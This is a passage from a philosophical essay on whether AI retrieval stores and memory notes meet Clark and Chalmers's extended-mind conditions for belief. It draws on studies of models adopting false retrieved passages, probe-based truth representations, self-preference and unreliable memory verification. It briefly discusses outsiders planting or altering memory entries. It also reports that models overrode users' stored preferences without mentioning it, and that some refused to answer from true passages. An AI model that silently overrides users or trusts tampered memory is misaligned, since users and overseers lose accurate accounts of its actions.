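The models accepted more false passages and used true ones less. When GPT-5.1 and o4-mini lost correct answers on true passages, they nearly always refused to answer instead. Sometimes both failures occurred on the same question. For example, one question asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in 2021. o4-mini declined to answer when the passage gave the right name, but repeated the wrong name when the passage gave a false one. It had answered correctly with either passage under the baseline prompt, so this behavior is neither default nor selective acceptance.

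GPT-5.1 could answer 1,422 of the questions by itself and could not answer about 400. Its overall rate of adopting false answers under the checking prompt was so high that, even if it adopted the false answer to every question it could not answer, it must also have done so for at least two-thirds of the questions it could answer. A fluent false passage can be relevant, complete and consistent, so it can pass every check on the list except a comparison with what the model knows.

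The instruction to prioritize the retrieved passage seems to make models adopt more false answers. On 902 questions about later events, Lai and Huang tried a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. All five models adopted more false answers than under the baseline prompt, and all five adopted fewer when the prompt also asked for a check. The prompts differed in other wording too, so the comparison doesn't perfectly separate the effect of priority from the effect of the check.

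When a prompt gave priority to the model's own knowledge and warned of misleading passages, the models recovered most of the correct answers they had abandoned under the checking prompt. GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of 552, and o4-mini recovered 611 of 707. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one percentage point of the baseline. But o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers on the 902 later questions, where it had no knowledge of its own to prefer.

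### Thinking before answering

Under the baseline prompt, o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was the most resistant of the five models on older events. Lai and Huang did not run it without reasoning, so we can't tell whether reasoning was the cause. The checking prompt also had its largest effect on o4-mini, which adopted 976 false answers that it had not adopted before and stopped adopting only six. Two other prompts that asked it to check the passage, one of them through several steps of evaluation, also made it adopt more false answers than the baseline did. These prompts told the model to think, but they also told it when to rely on the passage, and the extra thought may have helped it follow that instruction.

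Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge whether a proposed answer was valid, and in separate trials gave them the same proposal while they solved the problem. Models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had rejected as judges on logic problems, and up to 99.4% on some scientific problems. Extended deliberation reduced adoption in only one model.

Ahmed and colleagues found a similar gap with documents, though their evidence is weaker. A small Llama model labeled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also labeled 39 of the 87 current ones that way, so the label was not a reliable sign that it recognized outdated advice. In a separate test, when instructed to follow a document, the model gave up 35 of the 53 answers it had got right without one.

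### How much acceptance does the condition require?

Whether a model accepts retrieved text by default or selectively depends at least as much on the setting as on the model. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always accept a lone statement. When asked for their own judgment, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini become clearly selective about events they know, while DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick still accept most false passages. All of these models accept most of what they cannot judge.

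Taken literally, automatic endorsement requires accepting entries by default. Clark's later version requires only that Otto trust the notebook about as much as clear biological recall, and people don't accept everything they seem to remember. If Inga had a vague memory that the Museum of Modern Art was in Boston, she would probably dismiss it because it conflicts with too much else she remembers. By the same standard, a model can reject an entry that contradicts something it knows well and still trust its store in the ordinary way. It would fail the condition if it routinely disregarded entries it had no particular reason to doubt.

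The experiments provide little direct evidence of how often that happens, because researchers fill them with false documents about facts that models have already learned. Otto's notebook and most of the stores that people build for assistants contain few such entries. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated medical documents with current ones, models gave the right answer in at least 86 of 87 cases, including nearly all of those they had previously got wrong. The models had been told to follow the document, so this is a favorable case. The travel assistant's model has no memory of where Maria's sister lives, so Maria's file is more like Lai and Huang's questions about later events. On those questions, under the baseline prompt, six models adopted between 71.6% and 94.1% of the answers in false passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, and a person who accepted only that share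 of the entries in their own notebook would be rather skeptical of it.

The influence of the prompt is harder to reconcile with Otto's case. Nobody has to tell Otto each morning to trust his notebook, and one sentence at the top of a page would not make him stop. When the instruction changed, GPT-5.5 went from following a document every time to following it about one time in sixteen. It is hard to credit the bare model with settled trust in a store when its attitude changes with the prompt. But if the subject is the model with its scaffold, the standing instructions are part of the subject, and its trust can be as stable as they are. Two travel assistants built on the same model could then trust Maria's file to different degrees because their developers wrote different instructions.

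## Is following a retrieved text the same as endorsing it?

A model that gives the answer in a retrieved document may only be following an instruction. Clark and Chalmers required Otto to endorse what he reads in his notebook. In a comment on *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a blog post by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, Chalmers explained that by "endorse" he and Clark meant, more or less, "occurrently believe". When Otto reads "53rd Street", he believes at that moment that the museum is there. How often models follow documents therefore measures endorsement only if the models also take the documents to be true, or at least act in other ways as if they did.

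### Obeying, supposing and accepting

Suppose someone asks the travel assistant where Maria's sister lives, and it answers "Leeds", the city recorded in Maria's file. It may be obeying an instruction to answer from the file. It may be reasoning from the entry as a premise, like a student answering an exam question that begins "Suppose that gravity follows an inverse cube law". Or it may take the entry to be true.

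To test whether a model follows a retrieved text only because it was told to, we can remove the instruction. In Ahmed and colleagues' test of a small Qwen model, outdated medical documents turned about half as many correct answers into wrong ones without the instruction as with it. Obedience apparently explains much of the model's behavior under the instruction, but not all of it.

Another test is whether the system uses the entry when nobody asks about it. If Maria wants ideas for her sister's birthday, a system that accepts the entry should suggest a train to Leeds. A system that only follows an instruction to answer questions from the file might not. But this test does not separate acceptance from supposition, since a student can keep using a supposition throughout an exam. To tell them apart, we need to know how the system responds when someone asks what is actually true or challenges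 the claim.

A model's stated confidence and wording might also help show whether it endorses a retrieved text. "According to your file, she lives in Leeds" leaves open whether the file is right, but it is weak evidence of doubt. People who say "my diary says Tuesday" usually believe that it is Tuesday, and a developer may have told the model to name its sources. A stated probability would be more informative. But the experiments on knowledge conflicts mostly recorded which answer a model gave, not how sure it claimed to be or whether it attributed the answer to the document. Their results therefore don't show how often a model that follows a document also endorses it.

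### Using a claim and defending it

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use a false claim and whether they keep it when challenged. They gave 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the right figure is 350°F). One method was to put the claim in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before a conversation. They had Claude write 20 versions, each as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one. Another method changed the model's weights by training it further on 40,000 invented documents that fit the claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

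Slocum and colleagues then gave the model tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last. With either method, the model usually acted as if the claim were true, but less so when the claim flatly contradicted basic science or history. An instruction to repeat a claim on request would not explain this behavior.

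In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The model trained on documents usually kept the claim, while the model that had it only from the prompt often gave it up. The researchers also report that the model's internal representations of prompted claims differed from those of genuine knowledge. They conclude that the prompted model did not really believe the claims.

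We would expect a model to treat a premise this way, but the result is also compatible with the model giving up a belief for good reason. Most of the claims contradicted what the model had learned in training, so thinking from first principles gave it grounds to reject them. People also abandon false beliefs when someone shows them why they are false. The claims most like the entry about Maria's sister concerned events after the training cutoff, about which the model had no contrary knowledge. But Slocum and colleagues had created these claims by denying surprising events that really happened, so the model leaned toward the false version even without a prompt. They also tested system prompts, which carry a developer's authority, rather than passages returned by a search.

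Even claims trained into the weights did not have consistent effects. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

### Reading truth from internal states

A model's internal states might show directly which claims it treats as true. To test this, researchers train a probe, a classifier like those Cheng and colleagues used, on the model's internal states for statements known to be true or false. If the probe finds a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones, the researchers can check which side a new claim falls on.

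Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did this with Google's Gemma 3, using yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question q, the probe gave one score φ to the correct answer a⁺ and another to the incorrect answer a⁻. They added up the differences:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

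A positive margin means that the correct answers are on the "factual" side overall, and a negative one means that the incorrect answers are.

Lampinen and colleagues then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, the margin turned negative. One explanation they consider is that the probe had found the direction for the answer the model ought to give, which is usually also the true one. This seems more likely than the model having changed its belief about sound in a vacuum. A probe's result, like a count of answers, can therefore reflect obedience rather than acceptance.

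To avoid this, the researchers included opposite-day prompts when they trained the next probe. They used it on a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which a model talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative, even though other models had written the model's side of these conversations. When the researchers used a script in which two models argued for and against their own consciousness, the representations swung back and forth. A science fiction story, presented as a story, had a much weaker effect.

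Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role the conversation calls for. If so, a claim can move to the factual side because it is true for the character the model is playing, and the model is closer to supposing the claim than to accepting it. The weaker effect of the story suggests that framing matters too. Lampinen and colleagues tested conversations and stories, so we don't know whether a false claim in a retrieved document would also move to the factual side.

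*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding context usually increased the separation between true and false statements, and that relevant context usually caused larger changes than random context. But greater separation does not show that a false claim from the context is now grouped with the true statements. The researchers also caution that their models may not have learned the facts in the dataset used to study conflicts.

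It is also uncertain what such a direction represents. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on data in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with false ones. The model first memorized individual facts, then learned to separate true from false because this helped it predict the text that followed. Experiments with ordinary pretrained models fit this account. A direction learned this way could partly reflect how reliable the surrounding text seems, rather than the model's commitment to any one claim.

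### Dotto and the monitoring of memory

Aizawa argues in a blog post that trusting, or endorsing, what we recall is not part of what makes it a memory. He describes Dotto, a normal person who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although the names are always right. If memory required endorsement, Dotto wouldn't remember any names, which seems absurd. In a later version, a man trusts his memory for faces until an article wrongly persuades him not to. Aizawa suggests that the man still has the same memories.

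The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf replied that Dotto remembers the names but doesn't believe them, so endorsement could still matter for belief. Chalmers denied that the conditions were meant to be necessary. Aizawa then objected that if endorsing something just means believing it, the condition has very little content. Chalmers saw no problem in using occurrent belief to help explain dispositional belief. On his view, an entry is a clear case of a dispositional belief partly because it regularly produces an occurrent belief when Otto reads it.

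Weiskopf's distinction seems right, and it applies to retrieval stores. A system that always fetched the right entry but never relied on it would be like Dotto. It might have something we could call a memory, but it would not have a standing belief with that content.

Dotto is unusual, but Michaelian's *Is external memory memory?* (2012) argues that ordinary people don't automatically endorse what they recall either. They decide whether to accept a memory using cues such as how detailed it is, how well it fits with other information and how easily it came to mind, and they reject many. On this account, a store that its user trusted unconditionally would be *less* like biological memory than one whose entries the user sometimes rejected.

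Michaelian considers a weaker condition, which requires the subject to decide whether to endorse what they retrieve and to trust at least some of it. Otto meets this condition, although he happens to accept everything he retrieves. Michaelian still doesn't think Otto's notebook is memory, mainly because biological memory reconstructs its contents while a notebook preserves them.

"At least some" is too weak a test for belief, since readers of an unreliable newspaper also trust some of what it prints. Parsell (2006) instead describes the condition as endorsement by default, and holds that a source the subject has to cross-check heavily is not part of the mind. The subject can still monitor the source if the monitoring is quick and usually ends in acceptance. One commenter on Aizawa's post cites work in which Gilbert argues that people accept thoughts automatically and need effort to reject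 them.

### When someone alters the list

Psychologists have tested how far people trust their own external records. In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) had 72 students listen to four lists of about 20 words and type them into a computer file. After each list, the students counted backward by sevens for 30 seconds with the file out of sight. They then got the file back, wrote down the words they had heard, and rated their confidence in each. While they were counting after the fourth list, a researcher secretly added an unrelated word at the top or in the middle of the file.

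All 72 students wrote down the added word, but their average confidence that they had heard it was 46% when it was at the top of the list and 79% when it was in the middle, compared with 89% for the real words on that list. Of the 36 students who had it at the top, 17 gave 0%, as did 2 of the 36 who had it in the middle. Risko and colleagues suggest that some of them may have thought they were supposed to write whatever was in the file. If so, those students followed the file without endorsing it, which their written answers alone would not have shown.

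In a later experiment, Risko and colleagues asked 120 students about each word separately, again with the file available. About 78% said they had heard the added word, while they accepted 98% of the real ones. Once they no longer had the file, they accepted only 4% of completely new words, so the added word was believable because it was in the file. Students took about 1.6 seconds to accept a word added in the middle and 1.1 seconds to accept a real word in that position. This suggests that they did some monitoring even when they accepted the added word, although the difference was only marginal in a second analysis.

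Risko and colleagues also found that the added word could enter the students' own memories. In an experiment with 40 students, 60% later said, without access to the file, that the added word had been on the list. They said the same of 66% of the words they had really heard.

Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, tested whether people still accept what a file contains when they have a reason to doubt it. After the fourth list, the researchers told 32 students that a word had been added, then secretly added another to the fifth list. Acceptance of the added word fell from 94% to 72%, while acceptance of a real word next to it stayed at 100%.

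They repeated this online with 160 people, who had to type only the words they thought they had seen. The share who typed the added word fell from 78% to 41% among those told about the tampering, but only from 65% to 58% among those not told. Those who were told still typed the neighboring real word 90% of the time, compared with 93% before.

In another experiment, Pereira and colleagues told half the participants that they would not have their list during the test, then gave it to them anyway. Of these, 44% typed the added word, compared with 66% of those who had expected the list. The group that had not expected the list may have tried harder to memorize the words, or its unexpected return may have made them suspicious.

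At the end of each experiment, the researchers told participants that the last list might contain an added word and asked them to pick it out. Random guessing would succeed about 5% of the time.

| Experiment | Condition | Wrote down or accepted added word | Picked it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risko and colleagues, 1 | Top of list | 100% | 53% |
| Risko and colleagues, 1 | Middle of list | 100% | 28% |
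| Risko and colleagues, 2 | Middle of list | 100% | 28% |
| Risko and colleagues, 3 | Top of list | 77% | 27% |
| Risko and colleagues, 3 | Middle of list | 78% | 18% |
| Pereira and colleagues, 1 | Told of earlier tampering | 72% | 34% |
| Pereira and colleagues, 2 | Not told | 58% | 41% |
| Pereira and colleagues, 2 | Told of earlier tampering | 41% | 58% |
| Pereira and colleagues, 3 | Expected to have the list | 66% | 54% |
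| Pereira and colleagues, 3 | Did not expect to have it | 44% | 75% |

### Acceptance by default

People in these experiments mostly accepted what their files contained. When they learned of the tampering, they rejected more of the false entries without rejecting many of the real ones. This suggests a usable reading of the endorsement condition, in which a system endorses what it retrieves if it treats the entries as true when it reasons and acts, and stops only when it has specific reasons to doubt an entry or the store.

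Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology* points out that Otto cannot verify his notebook by consulting it, and has no reliable biological memory to check it against. A language model can check an entry about a famous museum against its parametric memory. But like Otto, it has nothing to check the entry about Maria's sister against, unless another entry or Maria herself gives it a reason for doubt.

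GPT-5.1 and o4-mini come closest to meeting the condition when the prompt asks for their own judgment. They are selective about claims concerning events they know and accept most other claims. We would still need to see them use the accepted claims in other tasks, as Slocum and colleagues' models did.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepts retrieved text by default, but it hardly treats its own knowledge as a reason to doubt the text unless the prompt tells it to. The near-universal acceptance of a lone sentence doesn't settle whether any model endorses it, since the model may only be supposing that the sentence is true.

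A model that follows a document only because the prompt says to does not meet the endorsement condition. A model with a scaffold that supplies a standing instruction could meet it, but only if the combined system relies on the stored entries when it plans and acts, not just when someone asks what they say.

The prompted models in Slocum and colleagues' experiments are harder to judge. They used the claims widely, and a model that endorses a claim could still give it up in response to a good argument, though not merely because someone expressed doubt. A better test would use entries that the model cannot check, such as where Maria's sister lives, and compare how it responds to challenges with and without a reason.

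## Does it matter who wrote the entry?

Accepting an entry on reading it is different from having accepted the information before it was stored. Otto does both. He wrote the museum's address in his notebook because he had learned it and believed it. Clark and Chalmers list this as the fourth feature of his case, the past-endorsement condition, which requires the earlier acceptance to explain why the entry is there. If Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street and a friend happened to copy the same address into his notebook from a guidebook, the entry would fail the condition, because Otto's earlier endorsement would not be why it was there.

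This condition could exclude most retrieval stores at once. Whether it should is probably the least settled part of the original argument.

### Keeping the condition or dropping it

Two cases show why Clark and Chalmers doubted the condition. In the first, Inga passes a poster for the museum every day without noticing it, and one morning walks straight to 53rd Street. In the second, someone has tampered with her memory so that she seems to have always known the address. In both cases it is natural to say that she believes the museum is on 53rd Street, although she never decided that it was.

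The condition also fits awkwardly with the rest of their argument, in which information counts as a belief because of the role it plays. In a footnote they allow history to be relevant as long as "the main burden is carried by features of the present". Otto will go to the same street whether he or a stranger wrote the entry. When they consider whether one person could hold another's beliefs, they ask for trust, reliance and accessibility, and don't mention past endorsement. They suggest that a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about his favorite meals. They also quote a newspaper article about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife's excellent memory for them. He may never have learned some of the names she supplied.

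Dropping the condition creates a problem that philosophers call cognitive bloat. Suppose Otto phones directory assistance whenever he needs a number, always gets through, and trusts the operator. He meets the other three conditions for every number in the directory, so he would already have beliefs about thousands of strangers' phone numbers. The problem is worse for a language model with always-on retrieval, because the scaffold ensures that the model constantly consults its store. If the model also accepts most claims that it cannot check, it would have beliefs about the contents of a million documents that it has never processed, including documents that contradict one another.

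Keeping the condition excludes the strangers' phone numbers, but it also helps critics of the extended mind. Under the condition, an entry becomes a belief because Otto consciously accepted it, which presumably happened in his head. Critics can then say that the notebook only stores the results of an ordinary, unextended mind. In *The Extended Mind Hypothesis and Phenomenal Consciousness*, Dumitru (2008) raises a related dilemma, arguing that the thesis leads to absurd attributions of belief without the condition, but that keeping it requires defenders to show that conscious experience also depends on things outside the head, which seems very hard to do. They may not need to show this, since Otto's experience of accepting the address could have happened entirely in his head even if the resulting belief is stored on paper.

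Clark's later list leaves out the past-endorsement condition. In the comments on *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Chalmers suggests that failing too many of the four conditions is a sign that something is not a belief. Aizawa asked how many were enough, offering versions that required one, two, three or all four. Counting conditions doesn't help much here, because the phone directory fails only one, and Wooden's wife may fail the same one. Some defenders of the thesis instead appeal to proper function, counting a process as cognitive if evolution selected it for cognitive work. This replaces one requirement about history with another, and critics reply that it still lets in cases that seem absurd.

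The directory and Otto's notebook differ in a way we would miss if we only counted how many conditions each meets. The directory's contents would be the same if Otto had never lived, while the notebook's entries depend on his judgment about what was true and worth keeping. An AI system's store can also depend on the system's judgment, and we can investigate whether it does without deciding whether the system is conscious.

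### A functional stand-in

Nobody knows whether any language model is conscious, so we can't tell whether one meets a condition that requires conscious endorsement. A functional version of the condition would require that the same system assessed the claim and saved it because of that assessment.

An assessment has to bear on whether the claim is true, and it has to be able to count against the claim. Software that rejects February 30 as a date checks only the form of an entry, and software that deletes duplicates checks only whether the entry is new. The word "because" means that a different assessment would have changed what was stored. Suppose Maria mentions "my sister's place in Leeds", and the travel assistant finds an earlier message saying that her sister lived in York. It asks about the discrepancy, Maria explains that her sister has moved, and it saves "Sister lives in Leeds". If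 Maria had replied that her sister was only renting a place for the summer, the assistant would have saved something else.

Under this version, a model can label a claim "supported" because its task calls for a label, without relying on the claim in anything else it does. That falls short of the occurrent belief Chalmers had in mind. When Otto accepts an address, he can also draw on everything he remembers about New York to reject it, whereas a software check may compare a claim with only three messages. If consciousness contributed to Otto's endorsement, this version leaves that out too. Nor can this version be a necessary condition for belief, because Inga never assessed the address on the poster. But it does identify entries that depend on the system's judgment, as Otto's entries depend on his.

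### Notes that a system wrote about a conversation

A note an agent writes after checking a fact, like the note about Leeds, meets the stand-in most clearly. But an agent can also save a guess. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes an agent that reads a half-finished thread, concludes that a customer has the enterprise plan, and saves that to memory. In a later session, the store returns the claim as a structured record with an identifier and a timestamp, which makes it look official. The agent has no more evidence for the claim than before.

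In many products, a separate background model reads the conversation afterward and extracts facts to save. If the subject is only the model that talks to Maria, a different model wrote those notes. If the subject includes the scaffold, the background model is part of it, which leaves the question of whether that part assesses anything.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 notes that memory systems had written about two collections of long conversations. The passages the systems cited did not sufficiently support 42.5% of the notes about one collection and 51.0% of those about the other. Liu and Zhao then searched the earlier conversation for up to 12 more passages per note and found the missing support in about 60% of these cases. Between 17% and 21% of all the notes remained unsupported. The search may have missed some evidence, and language models did most of the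 labeling, though people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of the labels.

The unsupported notes often combined things that were separately true. One conversation described a woman who hoped to found a sports academy and, elsewhere, a supportive circle of friends and contacts. The note recorded that she was building the academy with their support.

A system can have a model check each note before saving it. Liu and Zhao tested three models on 391 of the notes, 313 supported and 78 unsupported. Each cell shows the share of supported notes the model would have saved, then the share of unsupported notes.

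| Model | Cited passages only | More of the conversation | More of the conversation, claims and relations checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 90.4% / 84.6% | 90.1% / 80.8% | 90.7% / 76.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 83.7% / 66.7% | 97.1% / 76.9% | 93.9% / 59.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.6% / 83.3% | 97.4% / 89.7% | 97.4% / 88.5% |

If the checks decided what went into the store, the two figures in a cell would be far apart. Gemma's most detailed check comes closest, with a gap of about 35 points. Llama's gap is only about 8 points when it is given more of the conversation. With no check, 80% of the stored notes would have been supported. Llama's check would have raised this to about 81%, and Gemma's best check to about 86%. Most of the unsupported notes would have entered the store anyway, so it is hard to claim that these systems saved their notes *because* they had assessed them.

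Closer checking did not reliably help. When Liu and Zhao asked the models to confirm four additional details, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of a set of valid notes fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's barely changed. A model that rejects a true note because it has more details to check is not responding to the evidence. Scattered evidence caused the opposite error, accepting false notes. When false notes combined details from several passages, Qwen detected 8.6% of them with an overall judgment and 11.4% with a more detailed one.

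These results come from three mid-sized models with downloadable weights, and stronger models may check better. But the results do show that a "verification" step in a diagram of the scaffold is not evidence of endorsement. One would have to measure how much the step changes what the system saves.

### Text that other people wrote

When Maria writes a file of instructions for her assistant, she assesses what goes into it. If Otto's daughter filled in his notebook for him, he might rightly trust every page, but the entries would reflect her judgment of what is true. He could make them his own by going through them and crossing out what he doubted. An assistant could similarly compare Maria's file with its records and save the statements that pass the check.

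Some lines in such a file are instructions, which can't be beliefs because they aren't true or false. "My sister lives in Leeds" could be a belief, but "never book a flight before nine" is an instruction to the assistant. If an instruction has a mental counterpart, it is more like an intention.

A document in a third-party corpus fails the stand-in more plainly, since the system usually had no part in writing, checking or choosing it. The system may accept the document when a search returns it, but, like an entry in the phone directory, the document was already there and would have stayed if the system had rejected it. Who wrote a text matters less than who decided to keep it and why, so if the agent checks a passage and copies it into its notes, the copy passes even though a stranger wrote it. Otto could likewise cut a museum listing out of a newspaper and paste it into his notebook.

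Entries from different authors can conflict. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) tested three models with downloadable weights on 52 cases in which a memory of the user's history contradicted a procedure written by a developer. In one case, the memory recorded that the user had always deployed an application to one server address, while the procedure required a newer address. The user then asked the model to start the deployment, and Pandey recorded which address it chose. The table shows how often each model followed the procedure, excluding runs in which neither entry clearly prevailed.

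| Conflict about | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 52% | 81% | 88% |
| Steps to follow | 48% | 84% | 94% |
| Output format | 39% | 32% | 87% |
| Permissions | 77% | 97% | 28% |

The models did not consistently favor either author, and order also mattered. When Pandey moved the procedure next to the user's request, all three models followed it more often on facts and steps, but the two Llama models followed it less often on format. A person who settled such conflicts by following the nearer note would not seem to have a view about whose notes to trust.

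The wording of the entries may explain part of the pattern. In the deployment case, the procedure also stated that the old system was out of date, which is a reason to follow the procedure no matter who wrote it. Pandey wrote all the cases alone, and no one else has validated them.

In the permission cases, one source forbade an action that the other required. GPT-OSS-20B usually obeyed the user's prohibition and followed the procedure only 28% of the time. When Pandey added a sentence giving procedures precedence over memories, the model followed the procedure 90% of the time. Even with that sentence, Llama-3.3-70B followed the memory in 17% of the format cases, and the smallest model did so in most of the cases about facts and steps.

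In 89% of all runs, the model's output did not mention a conflict, partly because a model that acted through a tool call almost never produced any text alongside it. So a user whose stored preference was overridden would usually not find out from the reply.

### Do models favor their own writing?

If earlier endorsement affected how a model reads an entry, we might expect the model to trust its own writing more than other text. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) reports such a preference in older models. The researchers gave each model a question and two passages, one from Wikipedia and one the model had written, and only one of the two led to the right answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4 was right 91.3% of the time when its own passage was correct, but only 17.7% of the time when the Wikipedia passage was correct. It had answered all the questions in that second group correctly when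 it saw only the Wikipedia passage.

The researchers measured the preference as

(g − r)/(g + r)

where g is the share of answers that match the model's own passage and r the share that match the retrieved one. A model that always followed its own passage would score 1, and one that always followed the retrieved passage would score −1. They also looked at questions where the model's answer without any passage differed from both. There, GPT-3.5 followed its own passage 67.8% of the time and the retrieved one 12.9%, which gives 54.9/80.7 = 0.68. It returned to its original answer in only 0.9% of cases. Agreement with parametric memory therefore doesn't explain the preference, though a model that writes one answer into a passage and gives another when asked directly may not have had a settled answer.

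Much of the preference came from the form of the text. The models' passages shared more wording with the questions, and they were complete, whereas the retrieval system had cut the Wikipedia passages to a fixed length. When the researchers cut the generated passages in the same way, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama 2 13B. The models also favored passages that other models had written.

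*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) distinguishes a model's preference for its own text from a preference for model-written text in general. In the 2024 results, the average score was 0.595 when a model read its own passages and 0.447 when it read another model's. But the models also favored passages from a related model, such as the other size of Llama 2, almost as strongly as their own. With only four models, the estimate is also very uncertain.

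Żatuchin also reanalyzed a larger experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between human and model descriptions of products, papers and films. For products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5%. Across all three categories, the advantage for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, which is compatible with no advantage. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The experiment covers models released up to 2024, and choosing a product is quite different from believing a claim. Żatuchin also owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

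*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) provides more direct, though older, evidence on factual questions. It reports that models' preference for their own text when grading does not carry over to answering from retrieved passages. Żatuchin reviews newer studies of grading, including a 2026 test of 20 models on pairs of texts of equal quality, in which eight models favored their own text and nine favored the other. A preference can also enter earlier, during the search, because some search models rank generated passages above similar human-written ones. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces this to their training data.

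There is little sign that a model recognizes an entry as something it once endorsed, but it does respond to labels. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study in which labeling a text as the model's own changed the score the model gave it. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), models of every size relied more on an outdated entry when the researchers removed the label that marked it as a note. A system's earlier assessment can therefore influence later reading only if the scaffold keeps a record of it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, notes that if a system saves a memory without its source, a later check can examine the content but not the evidence behind it.

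Who wrote the entry matters when a company replaces the model. Suppose an earlier version checked where Maria's sister lives and saved the result, and a new version now reads the note. If a new model is a new mind, it is relying on a note that another mind wrote. If the subject is the larger system that keeps Maria's file through the upgrade, that system did assess the claim, so the note meets the past-endorsement condition. The new model might have rejected the same evidence, but this doesn't disqualify the note, since people also keep beliefs they accepted as children on grounds they would now find weak.

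### The tampered notebook

The past-endorsement condition also bears on the question Clark and Chalmers left open about a tampered notebook. Suppose a stranger changes "53rd Street" to "51st Street" in Otto's notebook overnight. Without the condition, Otto believes the museum is on 51st Street as soon as the entry is changed. With it, he doesn't believe this until he reads the page, though he has already lost his old belief because the entry that held it is gone.

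Otto's notebook and Twin Otto's now contain the same address, and both men will walk to the same wrong street. Only the history of the entries differs, since Twin Otto wrote 51st Street by mistake, and it seems pointless to explain one walk by a false belief and the other by something else. The parity principle supports the same conclusion. If a surgeon had altered Inga's memory overnight, most people would probably say she woke with a false belief about the museum. Clark and Chalmers also suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person, which makes good sense if the stranger has changed what Otto believes.

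Yet the altered entry fails the stand-in, as the phone directory does, because it did not get there through any judgment of Otto's. If we count the altered entry as a belief, we need another reason to exclude the directory. We could apply the condition to the store as a whole. Otto trusts the altered page because it is in *his* notebook, where nearly every other entry is there because he accepted it. The directory never had that connection with him. On this reading, a store can contain a few entries that its owner never assessed, just as Inga's memory can contain an address from a poster, but a store that strangers filled does not qualify. The line between the two is not sharp, and a notebook in which strangers had rewritten half the pages would be a hard case.

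The same reasoning applies if an outsider changes "Leeds" to "Leicester" in Maria's file. If the assistant checked most of the file before saving it, we can explain why it suggests a train to Leicester by a false quasi-belief that someone else planted. Research on corrupted memories, such as *Utility Under Attack* (2026), cautions that a trust label can record how an entry arrived but not whether it is true. A record of what the assistant originally assessed would help more, because the scaffold could compare it with the entry about to be used and find that the assistant never accepted that version.

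## Can integration come in degrees?

Most retrieval stores meet some but not all of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Clark and Chalmers allowed for such intermediate cases but gave no way to compare two stores that fall short in different respects. Many later philosophers have stopped asking whether a resource is part of its user's mind and instead describe how closely the two are integrated, on several dimensions.

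### Doing the same job or a different one

This shift came partly from a new argument for the extended mind. In *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, Sutton distinguishes between parity arguments, which rely on what inner and outer memory have in common, and complementarity arguments, which rely on how they differ. He borrows the psychologist Merlin Donald's terms "engrams" for memory traces in the brain and "exograms" for symbols outside it, such as the entries in Otto's notebook.

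Sutton agrees with Clark that parity does not require the notebook and the brain to work by the same mechanism, but he thinks one difference between them matters. Otto's entries are separate and do nothing until he reads them. If connectionist theories of memory are right, Inga's memories share one network of connections, so they blend, interfere with one another, and influence her thinking even when she isn't recalling them.

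For a defender of complementarity, differences between inner and outer resources are often the reason to use an outer one. *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (Heersmink, 2014) gives the example of an artist. A mental image is fairly fixed and holds little detail, so it is hard to find new shapes in it, but a sketch on paper can suggest them.

The contrast fits a language model unusually closely, because its parametric memory is much like the memory connectionists describe. No single weight holds the museum's address, and the weights that produce it also produce much else. The entry "Sister lives in Leeds" is separate from every other entry and keeps its exact wording, and the scaffold can correct it without retraining the model. A defender of parity would count the entry because it guides the travel assistant in the way a learned fact would. A defender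 of complementarity would point out that the weights don't change during use, so they can't store what Maria said three weeks ago.

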